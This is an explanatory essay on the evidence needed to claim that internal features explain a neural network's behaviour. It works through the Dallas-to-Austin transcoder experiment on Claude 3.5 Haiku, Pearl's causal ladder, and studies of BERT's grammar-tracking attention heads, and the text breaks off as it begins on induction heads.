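# What justifies believing that an internal feature explains a neural network's behaviour

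## What an interpretability claim says and what could support it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the computations that the trained network performs. For most of what a large model can do, nobody has worked out what those computations are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, traces the question of what networks compute back at least to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that units in a trained network could come to encode recognisable features of the things it represented.

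Mechanistic interpretability looks for the parts of a network responsible for a given computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: take the network apart, propose a role for each part, and check the proposal. The check matters because a proposed role can sound right and fit plenty of data even when the network is doing something else.

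### Parts, features and tests

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It does this by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at a layer for a particular input are its activations at that layer. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

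Most current language models are transformers, which contain attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between token positions. Each has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much one position should draw on each of the others. MLPs are blocks of simple units ("neurons") that process one position at a time.

Most neurons and attention heads don't have a single role. Sharkey's review describes neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and attention heads with a similar mixture of roles. Researchers therefore often look for meaning in directions instead. If a layer has a thousand activations, they form a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted combination of the thousand numbers. A feature is a direction, or a subspace made up of several directions,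 that someone claims represents something, such as Texas. The word has other uses in the literature, but this is close to the definition in *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stricter causal standards in the field. *Position* defines a feature as just a subspace, and treats its meaning as a matter for further evidence. Any direction counts as a feature under that definition, so the hard part is showing that it represents Texas.

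Four tools do most of that work.

- A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off the activations, for instance whether a film review is positive. The network itself runs undisturbed.
- **Ablation** removes or neutralises a component, often by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, so that researchers can see what changes in the output.
- **Activation patching** copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the output moves towards what the first prompt would have produced, the activation carried something that matters to the output.
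- **Steering** adds a direction to the activations or subtracts it. In symbols, the experimenter replaces an activation $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push.

A claim that an internal feature explains a behaviour relates an indicator metric to a target metric. The indicator metric is an interpretable quantity measured inside the network, such as how strongly a Texas feature is active or how closely an attention head's pattern matches a grammatical parse. The target metric is the behaviour or performance that the indicator should help to explain. It might be a single answer, a score on a capability test, or the model's validation loss, which is its average prediction error on data it was not trained on.

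An interpretability claim asserts a link between an indicator, such as an attention head's agreement with a parse, and a target, such as the validation loss. That link needs its own evidence, because measuring both quantities precisely does not show whether the head's behaviour affects the loss.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person probably would. It might instead have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training, in which case it need not have used Texas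 as an intermediate step. The output is the same either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model to find out which explanation was right.

The researchers trained a substitute for Haiku because its neurons are too mixed in their roles to interpret directly. The main part of the substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, takes in Haiku's activations and tries to reproduce the outputs of its MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of directions. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper, reports that about 235 of them are active on an average token. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret. The researchers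 can then trace which features feed into which on a single prompt, and they call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed into features that promote saying the name of a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-city features both feed into features that promote saying "Austin". The researchers labelled each feature after reading samples of text on which it is active, and they grouped related features by hand. The labels are rough. For example, one of the "Texas" features is active on text about law and government in Texas.

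The indicator is the activity of the Texas features, and the target is the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested the link between them in Haiku itself. Each transcoder feature corresponds to directions in the original model's activations, so researchers can shift the activations along those directions and observe the output. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

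The researchers then asked the model the same question about Oakland and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is a better test than suppression alone. Suppressing a component can spoil an answer in many ways, so a spoiled answer says little about what the component did. The swap tests a prediction of one specific wrong answer out of the model's whole vocabulary. It also left the word "Dallas" in the prompt, so whatever the model had memorised about Dallas and Austin was still available but didn't determine the answer. The answer was Sacramento, whereas a general push towards Californian things might as easily have produced Los Angeles. The model therefore seems to combine the state with the request for a capital, as the two-step account requires.

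### Whose features are they?

The features in this experiment belong to the transcoder, and the transcoder is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues put its normalised reconstruction error on Haiku at 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model they also checked how often the best replacement model's top choice of next token matched the original's, and the figure was 50%. (They had left out the easy cases, where the original was more than 80% confident, so 50% is less bad than it sounds.)

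For any single prompt, the researchers can make the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly. They add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they took in the original. Because the researchers built in this match, it is no evidence that the two models work the same way inside. The graph also cannot explain why the model's attention went where it did, because the attention patterns are copied from the original.

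It would count as evidence if the corrected substitute and the underlying model responded alike to the same disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness, and their results are mixed. Influence between pairs of features in the graph had a decent correlation (0.72) with the measured effect of ablating one feature on the other's activity. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The discrepancies compounded over further layers, much faster in the sizes of the effects than in their directions.

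This is why it matters which model produced "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use the Dallas experiment as their benchmark for a properly tested explanation. In their reading, the features come from the transcoder but the effect occurs in the original model, and a substitute that badly misdescribed the original would tend to predict effects that don't occur. They conclude that the problem is smaller than it looked but remains. That seems right, because the swap shows that pushing Haiku's activations along certain directions has the effect one would expect if those directions meant Texas and California, but not that Haiku's own computation divides into the units the transcoder found.

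Changes in other features are weaker evidence than changes in the answer. The intervention technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. Depending on the layers involved, the finding that suppressing the Dallas feature weakened the Texas feature may be partly an artifact of the method. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat effects on the model's output as their most important validation.

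### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, usually pictured as the rungs of a ladder. Evidence that answers a question on one rung does not in general answer questions on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, and the Dallas example raises a question on each rung.

**Association** between a feature and an answer means that knowing the activation $\mathbf{h}$ changes what one should expect of the output $\mathbf{y}$, so that $p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{h}) \neq p(\mathbf{y})$. To test for it, one might collect a few hundred prompts about cities in different states and check whether the Texas features are active when the model answers "Austin". A probe provides the same kind of evidence. A positive result would justify saying that one can read the state from the activations, but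 not that the model computes the capital from the state.

Two networks could both complete a sentence about Dallas with "Austin" but reach the answer differently. One identifies the state from the city, then the capital from the state. The other has memorised that this sentence ends in "Austin". It also activates Texas features whenever Dallas is mentioned, because they help it predict other words in texts about Dallas, but those features have no influence on this answer. A probe would do equally well on both networks. Even unlimited data from undisturbed runs on such prompts might not distinguish them, because Texas and "Austin" always occur together in both.

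**Intervention** tests whether changing the feature changes the answers. Pearl writes $do(\mathbf{h} := \tilde{\mathbf{h}})$ when an experimenter sets $\mathbf{h}$ to a chosen value rather than observing it at that value. The quantity of interest is $p(\mathbf{y} \mid do(\mathbf{h} := \tilde{\mathbf{h}}))$, normally averaged over a set of prompts. Ablation, patching and steering are all interventions. So is the California swap, which distinguishes the two imaginary networks because the first would now answer "Sacramento" and the second would still answer "Austin".

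Haiku output "Sacramento", which rules out the second network, but it does not fully match the first either. Lindsey and colleagues found direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features alongside the route through Texas, and they describe these connections as a shortcut that coexists with the two-step reasoning. The swap therefore shows that the Texas features are sufficient to redirect the answer, but not that they are necessary for "Austin", because the shortcut might have been enough without them. Suppressing the Dallas features cannot settle this, since both routes start from Dallas.

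The Sacramento result concerns one prompt, so it doesn't establish what happens "on average". Some of the other replacements the researchers tried, in which the injected features did not stand for a US state, needed a stronger push before the output changed. To measure an average effect, one would want to repeat the swap over many cities and states, at a strength fixed in advance, and count how often the answer changed to match. One would also want the same count for features picked at random, because a hard enough push in almost any direction might change the answer from "Austin", though it would be surprising if many random pushes produced "Sacramento".

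**Counterfactual** questions are about a single case, such as whether a model that answered "Austin" to a given prompt would have answered differently if the Texas features had been different. In symbols, the question is whether $\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \tilde{\mathbf{h}}}(\mathbf{x}_0)$, the output for the same prompt $\mathbf{x}_0$ with the features changed, differs from the actual output. An average over prompts cannot answer this, because a swap that works on 80% of prompts may fail on this one.

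Joshi and colleagues argue that most of the evidence interpretability papers present as counterfactual belongs on the intervention rung of Pearl's causal ladder. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense requires inferring the background conditions that produced the actual run, making the change, and working out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. They argue that patching makes the change but does not provide a model of what to hold fixed.

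This is too strict for some questions about a neural network. A patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it, but a researcher can run the same weights on the same prompt again and change one thing. Such a rerun can show that Haiku would have said "Sacramento" to this prompt if these activations had taken these values. It cannot show whether Haiku would still have said "Austin" if it had not represented Texas until someone decides what not representing Texas means. The features could be set to zero, set to their average, or replaced with California's. In the suppression experiments, Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their original value, which no ordinary prompt would ever produce, since the transcoder's features cannot go below zero. Someone must also decide what to do with the shortcut. If it stays in place, Haiku may well still say "Austin" without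 representing Texas. These choices can change the answer, and running the experiment does not settle them.

### Present, used, explanatory

A person who hears that Haiku "has a Texas feature" could come away believing any of several things, and they need different support.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the network's activations. Association is enough to support this, provided the probe finds the information rather than supplying it. Joshi and colleagues cite the example of BERT, an earlier Google language model whose activations allow a simple probe to predict a word's part of speech with more than 97% accuracy. John Hewitt and Percy Liang then showed that similar probes could also reach high accuracy on randomly assigned labels, so part of such a score may reflect what the probe has memorised.

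To justify believing that the model uses the information, we need to intervene on it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How easily a probe could extract a property did not predict how much the model depended on it. There is good evidence that Haiku uses its Texas features, at least on this prompt, because changing them changed the answer.

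A model can use a feature that does little to explain the behaviour in question. Haiku uses the "say a capital" features, since without them it stops naming capitals. These features help explain why it said "Austin" rather than a word that isn't a capital, but not why it said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", which requires the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues note that a large share of the active features on any prompt are "boring" in this sense. When a model adds numbers, for example, it needs many features that only indicate that the text is about numbers and don't affect which number it gives. Whether a feature explains anything depends on exactly what is to be explained, and a claim that leaves this vague is hard to test.

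Published claims are often vague about this. Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of the evidence with the rung implied by the wording for 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had shown. The count is only a rough guide because it depends on assigning each common verb to a rung, and an author who writes that a layer "encodes" sentiment may mean only that a probe can find it there. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. But readers cannot tell which sense was meant, and the stronger one is usually more interesting.

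How much an explanation must cover also depends on its target. Sharkey's review counts someone as understanding a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, the Texas features explain one answer well, because the two-step account correctly predicted the effect of a particular swap. If the target is Haiku's general ability to answer two-step questions, the same experiment is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes. Haiku might rely mainly on the shortcut for other two-step questions, and we can't estimate how often from the Dallas result.

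## Grammar-tracking attention heads in BERT

The Texas features were used to explain one answer, whereas claims about grammar in BERT, the older Google model, try to explain how well the model predicts words in general, or how reliably it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. BERT is a masked language model, which means it learns by filling in words hidden at random, using the text on both sides of the gap. During training, some of its attention heads come to follow grammatical relations without being designed to. One head links objects to their verbs, for example, and another links articles to their nouns. The fact that these heads follow grammar does not by itself show that they are why BERT is good at it.

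Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models develop during training, thinks researchers accepted this conclusion too easily. She argues in her essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that interpretability researchers often take the link between indicator and target for granted, using BERT's grammar heads as her test case.

### Heads that match a parse

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies, called its parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests" and the parent of "nests" is "builds". The usual score for a parser is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which it finds the right parent, ignoring the type of link.

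*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) tested each of the 144 attention heads in the standard-sized BERT as a simple parser. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention. On Wall Street Journal sentences, one head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule of the form "always pick the word two places to the left". Another head linked articles and similar words to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the best such rule.

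The comparison with a fixed-position rule is important because much of English grammar links neighbouring words. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "bird nest", the best head scored 70.4%, barely above the 70.2% scored by always picking the next word. No single head did well on all relations together (the best scored 34.5%, against 26.3% for that rule). Clark and colleagues say that individual heads do not capture dependency structure as a whole.

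Heads did better in combination. A probe that weighted the attention of all the heads according to the words involved reached a UAS of 77. The same probe reached only 30 on a BERT whose weights were random apart from its word and position embeddings. A simple network that used only word meanings and the distances between words reached 58. So training puts syntactic information into the attention patterns, though a parser can recover many dependencies from word meanings and distances alone.

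This evidence comes from observing a trained model, and Clark and colleagues interpreted it cautiously. They described the syntax as a by-product of training and said they wanted to find out what the model had learned, rather than to explain its predictions.

### Pruning heads in translation models

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tried removing heads. Saphra's essay counts this as causal evidence about the same phenomenon, but the networks were translation models, so any conclusion about BERT is by analogy. They translated English into Russian, German or French, and the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, had 48 heads.

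The researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every gate left open. This pushed the model to close the gates that mattered least to its performance. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. On one English–Russian dataset, the full model scored about 29.6, and removing 38 of its 48 encoder heads lowered the score by 0.15. On film subtitles, a model with four heads scored within 0.25 of the full model. Heads that attended to adjacent words or followed a particular grammatical relation tended to be removed last.

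Saphra's summary, that pruning syntactic heads damages performance more than pruning others, slightly overstates the result. The encoder kept adjusting while the gates closed, so the experiment shows which heads are most worth keeping once the rest of the encoder has adapted, not how much harm losing a given head would do by itself. As heads were removed, some of the remaining ones that had attended to adjacent words also began to follow grammatical relations. If the encoder rebuilds a function after losing the head that performed it, the function is probably useful for translation, even if that particular head is replaceable.

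### By-products, leftovers and scaffolding

Saphra argues that observing and ablating a finished model could still mislead in more than one way, even if someone repeated the pruning experiment on BERT and got the same result.

A structure may be a by-product of training that has no effect on the output, like the traits evolutionary biologists call spandrels. BERT has a pattern roughly like this. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the marker that separates two passages of text. Yet they estimated that from layer 5 onwards, changing this attention would hardly change the model's loss. They suspect that heads attend to the marker when their usual function doesn't apply. Someone who measured only the attention would have thought the marker extremely important.

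Ablation also fails when a structure is a leftover, like the human tailbone. BERT might first learn grammar through specialised heads and later develop a better representation elsewhere. By then, other components would have adjusted to the heads' output, some by cancelling it. If a researcher then removed the heads, the cancelling components would have nothing to cancel and would distort the result. The model would get worse, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it still relied on the heads for grammar.

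Some features do seem to be left over from earlier in training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the history of research on selective neurons, which respond to only one of the classes that a network has to tell apart. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos found that this selectivity, which had made the neurons look ideal for interpretation, could harm performance. Omkar Ranadive and colleagues traced the selectivity to an early period of training, the only time when the networks needed it.

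The opposite mistake is to infer that a structure never mattered because the model can now do without it. Saphra compares a structure that mattered earlier to the webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal can develop wings. Voita and colleagues trained a model from scratch with only the small set of heads that had survived pruning. In the most heavily pruned version, the model trained from scratch scored 28.41 BLEU and the pruned one scored 28.90. The difference is small, but the pruned model scored higher in every configuration they list. The extra heads seem to have helped the model learn, although the finished model could do without them.

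### The prinia's egg

Saphra takes her remedy from ornithology. The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird, lays eggs with swirls and speckles unique to each female. European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they work like a signature, allowing a prinia to spot eggs that a cuckoo finch has laid in her nest.

Swynnerton's account won over the camouflage theory because several kinds of evidence supported it, while the camouflage theory was supported only by how the eggs looked. Birds that parasites favour as hosts lay eggs with more individual markings than other birds do. Egg patterns are more elaborate on continents where brood parasites have lived longer. And when a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its eggs lose their intricate markings over generations.

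Saphra sorts such evidence in two ways. It can be observational, correlational (using natural variation) or causal (using an intervention), and it can come from a finished product or from its development. For BERT's grammar heads, this gives six questions:

| Evidence | From finished models | From training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do a trained model's heads match a parse? | Does the match appear around the time when loss falls or grammar improves? |
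| Correlational | Do trained models with higher UAS have lower loss or better grammar? | In runs where UAS rises earlier, does grammar also improve earlier? |
| Causal | Does removing the heads from a trained model harm it? | Does preventing or encouraging the heads during training change what the model learns? |

The grid is more a checklist than a ranking, and some evidence is hard to place in it. Saphra treats the comparison between continents as developmental observation, but it could equally be a correlation across separate populations. The grid still helps show gaps in the evidence. Clark and colleagues answered one question for BERT, and Voita and colleagues answered one for translation models. Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues, with Saphra as senior author, addressed three of the others in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They call the tendency to form grammar-tracking heads syntactic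 attention structure (SAS).

### Twenty-five finished models

Chen and colleagues measured SAS with a simpler method than Clark's best probe. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that a head pays from word $i$ to word $j$, the head's guess for the parent of word $x_i$ is

$$f(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\, \max(\alpha_{ij}, \alpha_{ji}),$$

the word with the strongest attention link to $x_i$ in either direction. For each grammatical relation they chose the head that guessed best, and the accuracy of these chosen heads over all relations is the UAS. The correct answers came from an automatic parser.

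The two targets were the model's loss on masked words and its score on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

Chen and colleagues first looked at the MultiBERTs, a public collection of 25 BERT models that differ only in their random training seed. Random variation suits this purpose because nothing systematic distinguishes a model with high UAS from one with low UAS. Saphra compares this to studying adopted children to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Across the MultiBERTs, UAS did not correlate significantly with either target.

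They report odd figures for this, $R^2 = -2821$ for loss and $R^2 = -317$ for BLiMP. $R^2$ normally measures the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for, and an ordinary least-squares line cannot score below zero on the data used to fit it. Negative values mean that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, so these values reflect how they were computed more than how strong the relationship is. The evidence for the relationship is the scatter of the 25 points.

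A null result like this is also compatible with a strong causal effect. Suppose the target depends on UAS through $y = a + bx + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is UAS and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that varies between seeds. The squared correlation is then

$$r^2 = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If all 25 models developed much the same structure, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is tiny and so is $r^2$, however large $b$ is. Saphra makes the same point in words. Also, with only 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level.

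The result makes UAS a poor guide for choosing among normally trained BERTs, since those with higher scores aren't noticeably better, but it does not show that SAS is irrelevant. Correlations are more informative when training runs differ a lot. Biderman and colleagues mention work by Li and others, who trained hundreds of small models and related particular attention patterns to how each model handled unfamiliar inputs.

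### Watching the structure appear

Chen and colleagues then retrained BERT with three random seeds, saving copies during training. UAS stayed low until about 20,000 steps, then rose sharply. The loss fell steeply over roughly the same period, between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply after UAS had levelled off, while the loss was still falling.

To avoid picking these moments by eye, they defined the onset of a change in a metric $f$ as the step $t$ that maximises

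$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)],$$

which is roughly where the curve accelerates most. They also checked that the jumps were not artifacts of scoring. Accuracy can leap when a model's confidence merely creeps past a threshold, but the jumps remained when they replaced both accuracy scores with continuous ones. They remained, too, when the researchers measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps. Five of the MultiBERTs come with intermediate copies, and these are consistent with the pattern, although the copies are too far apart to show which change came first.

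The order of events is some evidence that the heads were responsible for the improvement in grammar, since they could hardly have been if grammar had improved before they appeared. But other things also changed when UAS jumped. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, suddenly improved, as did BERT's ability to predict a word from both short and long contexts. Two measures of the complexity of its internal representations rose sharply. Any of these changes might have led to the improvement in grammar, or all of them might share a cause. A loss curve can't identify the cause either, because a bump or plateau can have several, as the tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out about loss curves in general.

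### Changing the structure during training

The remaining step was to intervene. Chen and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on masked words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words whose parent is $x_i$, and $\gamma$ adds the strongest attention from any head in one direction between the two words to the strongest in the other direction. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between grammatically related words, which suppresses SAS, while a negative $\lambda$ rewards that attention. They trained three models in each condition, and also tried applying the penalty only briefly at the start of training. The table gives averages with standard errors (BLiMP in percentages). Lower loss is better.

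| Condition | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 74 ± 2 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 75 ± 5 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 67 ± 3 | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 62 ± 5 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 74 ± 1 | 2.17 ± 0.04 | 77 ± 1 |
| SAS suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 75 ± 1 | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 76 ± 2 |

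In the suppressed models, UAS never jumped and performance on grammar was worse. At 300,000 steps they scored 12 points above chance on BLiMP, compared with 25 for ordinary BERT. With only three runs per condition, this 13-point gap is slightly less than twice its standard error, so its size is quite uncertain, though the gap at 100,000 steps passed a one-sided significance test. The effect on loss is much clearer. At 100,000 steps, suppression raised loss by 0.25, which means the typical probability the model gives to the right word falls by about a fifth, assuming natural logarithms.

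Chen and colleagues conclude that SAS is necessary for BERT to develop grammatical capabilities. "Necessary" is too strong, because the model still gets 62% to 67% of the pairs right without SAS. Elsewhere, they accept that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these capabilities.

Rewarding SAS also supports the link, because it made both UAS and BLiMP scores jump earlier. This rules out one explanation for the original sequence, that grammar takes about that many steps to learn and the heads happen to develop slightly sooner.

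### What else the penalty changed

An intervention on SAS supports a claim about SAS only if it leaves other things roughly unchanged. The penalty here doesn't meet this condition, because grammatically related words are often neighbours, and penalising attention between them also penalises attention to nearby words in general. In Clark's data, for example, the fixed-position rule that an adjective's parent is the next word is right 68% of the time.

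In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that the suppressed models no longer gave most of their attention to the nearest words. At first, these models improved faster than ordinary BERT at predicting words from context, learning to use the longest contexts first and shorter ones later. The researchers call this an alternative strategy, based more on long-range meaning than on local structure. It provides a rival explanation for the BLiMP scores. The suppressed models may be bad at grammar because they can't easily attend to the next word, whether or not anything in them tracks grammatical relations.

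A control run could help to separate the effect of losing syntactic attention from the penalty's other effects. It would apply an equally strong penalty to attention to words that are as far away as the true syntactic parent but in the opposite direction. If the BLiMP score fell just as much, the damage would come from losing local attention or from having any penalty at all. If it fell much less, syntax would look more important.

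A second problem is that suppression may have been incomplete, in which case the experiment understates how much grammar-tracking attention matters. The penalty depends only on the strongest head for each pair of words, so three heads that each put 0.2 of their attention on the parent incur a third of the penalty of one head that puts 0.6 on it, although the total is the same. A suppressed model could therefore keep tracking grammar by spreading this attention across several heads. UAS might not detect this, because it relies on the best single head for each relation.

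Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention may affect some entangled factor, but argue that because it targets syntax, any such factor should be closely associated with SAS. They also point out that when they changed the timing of the jump in UAS, the rise in BLiMP still followed it. This is good evidence against coincidence, but weaker evidence against a companion such as local attention, because the penalty would shift the companion along with SAS. The experiment supports a link between grammar and something that includes SAS, but doesn't show how much of the effect is due to the grammatical relations themselves.

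### Why more structure did not help

Rewarding grammar heads produced by far the worst loss in the table, although one might expect it to improve the model if these heads help BERT. At 100,000 steps, these models' loss was 0.62 higher than ordinary BERT's, more than double the increase from suppressing the heads. Their BLiMP scores were about the same as ordinary BERT's.

The loss may rise partly because the reward never stops, so the model keeps concentrating attention on related words even when attending to other words would help it predict the hidden word. That would raise the loss whatever SAS does in a normal model, and a similar reward for a useless attention pattern would probably do so too.

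Chen and colleagues instead think that SAS crowds out a better strategy. Networks tend to learn simple strategies first, and one that works tolerably well can keep them from learning a better one. As evidence, they report that models in which SAS was suppressed for the first 3,000 steps later acquired it faster and more strongly, and had a slightly lower loss than ordinary BERT at 100,000 steps (1.75 against 1.77). This evidence is weak, because the researchers chose 3,000 steps for giving the lowest test loss at 100,000, which biases the comparison in its favour, and the advantage had gone by 300,000. The timing of the suppression had more striking effects. Models that spent too long under the penalty never acquired SAS, and those released midway through the switch to the alternative strategy performed worst of all.

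The BLiMP scores suggest a third possibility, that grammatical ability requires a certain amount of SAS but doesn't improve with more. This would also explain the null result across the MultiBERTs, since ordinary BERTs would all have enough SAS for the differences between them not to matter. Promoting SAS would help a model reach the same grammatical ability sooner, and only suppressing it would do lasting harm. This explanation fits all three results, but it was devised after they were known. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ would test it. If it is right, BLiMP scores should hold steady under a weak penalty and fall once UAS drops below some level.

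Either way, more SAS went with a much worse loss but no change in grammatical ability. Saphra's essay connects SAS to "model performance, in particular through linguistic capabilities", but the evidence supports the link to linguistic capabilities much better than the link to model performance.

### Does an explanation need a history?

One can object that this training history is irrelevant because BERT's output depends only on its weights and the input sentence. Two networks with identical weights would behave identically even if one had learned grammar early and the other late. A full account of the computation would explain why BERT prefers "themselves" to "himself" in a given sentence, and knowing how the weights came about would add nothing.

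The objection is correct about what a full account would contain, but nobody has one for BERT. The partial accounts rely on methods that can make by-products and leftovers of training look important, so training history can help as evidence. For example, if BERT's grammar had kept improving while its grammar heads faded, there would be reason to doubt an ablation that made the heads look important.

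Experiments on training have a similar problem, because a BERT trained under a penalty on SAS is not equivalent to an ordinary BERT with SAS removed. Its poor grammar suggests that training needs SAS, or something close to it, to reach good grammar. It doesn't show that ordinary BERT still uses SAS at the end of training, because SAS might be needed early on and later become idle. Chen and colleagues suppressed SAS from the beginning, either throughout training or for an initial stretch, so their experiments can't separate these cases. A better test would let the heads form and suppress them only after BLiMP scores had risen. If grammar survived, the heads were needed only earlier in training. Showing that BERT's grammar heads explain what the finished BERT does still requires a careful intervention on the finished BERT, since the pruning results come from translation models.

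Biderman and colleagues answer the objection by preferring to ask why a model developed a behaviour, rather than why it did something on a given input. (Saphra is also an author here, so her essay and the two papers are not independent sources.) They grant that the question about a given input matters to companies that must vouch for a product, but consider it scientifically limited because its answer covers one set of weights, while an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces. This seems a fair description of two different needs, since someone investigating a particular failure in a deployed model has to explain that model's behaviour on the input, while predicting whether the next model will fail in the same way requires an account of training.

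They propose three abilities as signs that researchers understand training, each harder than the one before.

- **Predict:** forecast a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it starts.
- **Intervene:** notice during training that a run is heading somewhere undesirable, and redirect it.
- **Design:** choose the properties first, then construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

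Biderman and colleagues treat these as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying enough settings, without knowing why either works.

BERT's grammar heads do reasonably well on prediction and intervention. The jump in UAS came at a consistent point in all three ordinary runs and preceded the rise in BLiMP, though to count as a prediction, the forecast would have to be made in advance, on new runs. Biderman and colleagues cite shifting the jump as confirmation of the link, and it did move grammatical performance in the expected direction. The case is weakest on design, because the one recipe that improved on ordinary training was found by trying different lengths of suppression, and its benefit was temporary.

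These tests are also expensive because they require retraining the model. A university group can retrain BERT a few times per condition, but hardly anyone can do the same with the largest commercial models. As alternatives, Biderman and colleagues point to public collections of models with intermediate copies and known training data, and to forecasts from smaller models. Researchers can now predict a large model's loss from smaller ones with reasonable accuracy, but forecasts of particular capabilities are much less developed. The BERT experiments also don't show that the same heads would matter in the same way at a larger scale.

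## Induction heads and learning from context

Induction heads continue patterns that have already appeared in a text. As with the work on BERT's grammar heads, it was unclear exactly what they were supposed to explain. Researchers built an unusually thorough case that they explain "in-context learning", but the phrase had two meanings. The evidence mostly concerned how much a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text. Many people took it to explain how a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, but later experiments suggest that a different kind of head matters more for that.

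### How an induction head continues a pattern

If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. Suppose a model splits the name "Dursley" into two tokens, "Durs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once in the text. When "Durs" appears again, two attention heads in different layers can together predict "ley".

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies across which token that was. The activations at the first "ley" now record that "Durs" came before it.
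2. When the text reaches "Durs" again, the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds the first "ley".
3. The induction head attends to that "ley" and raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

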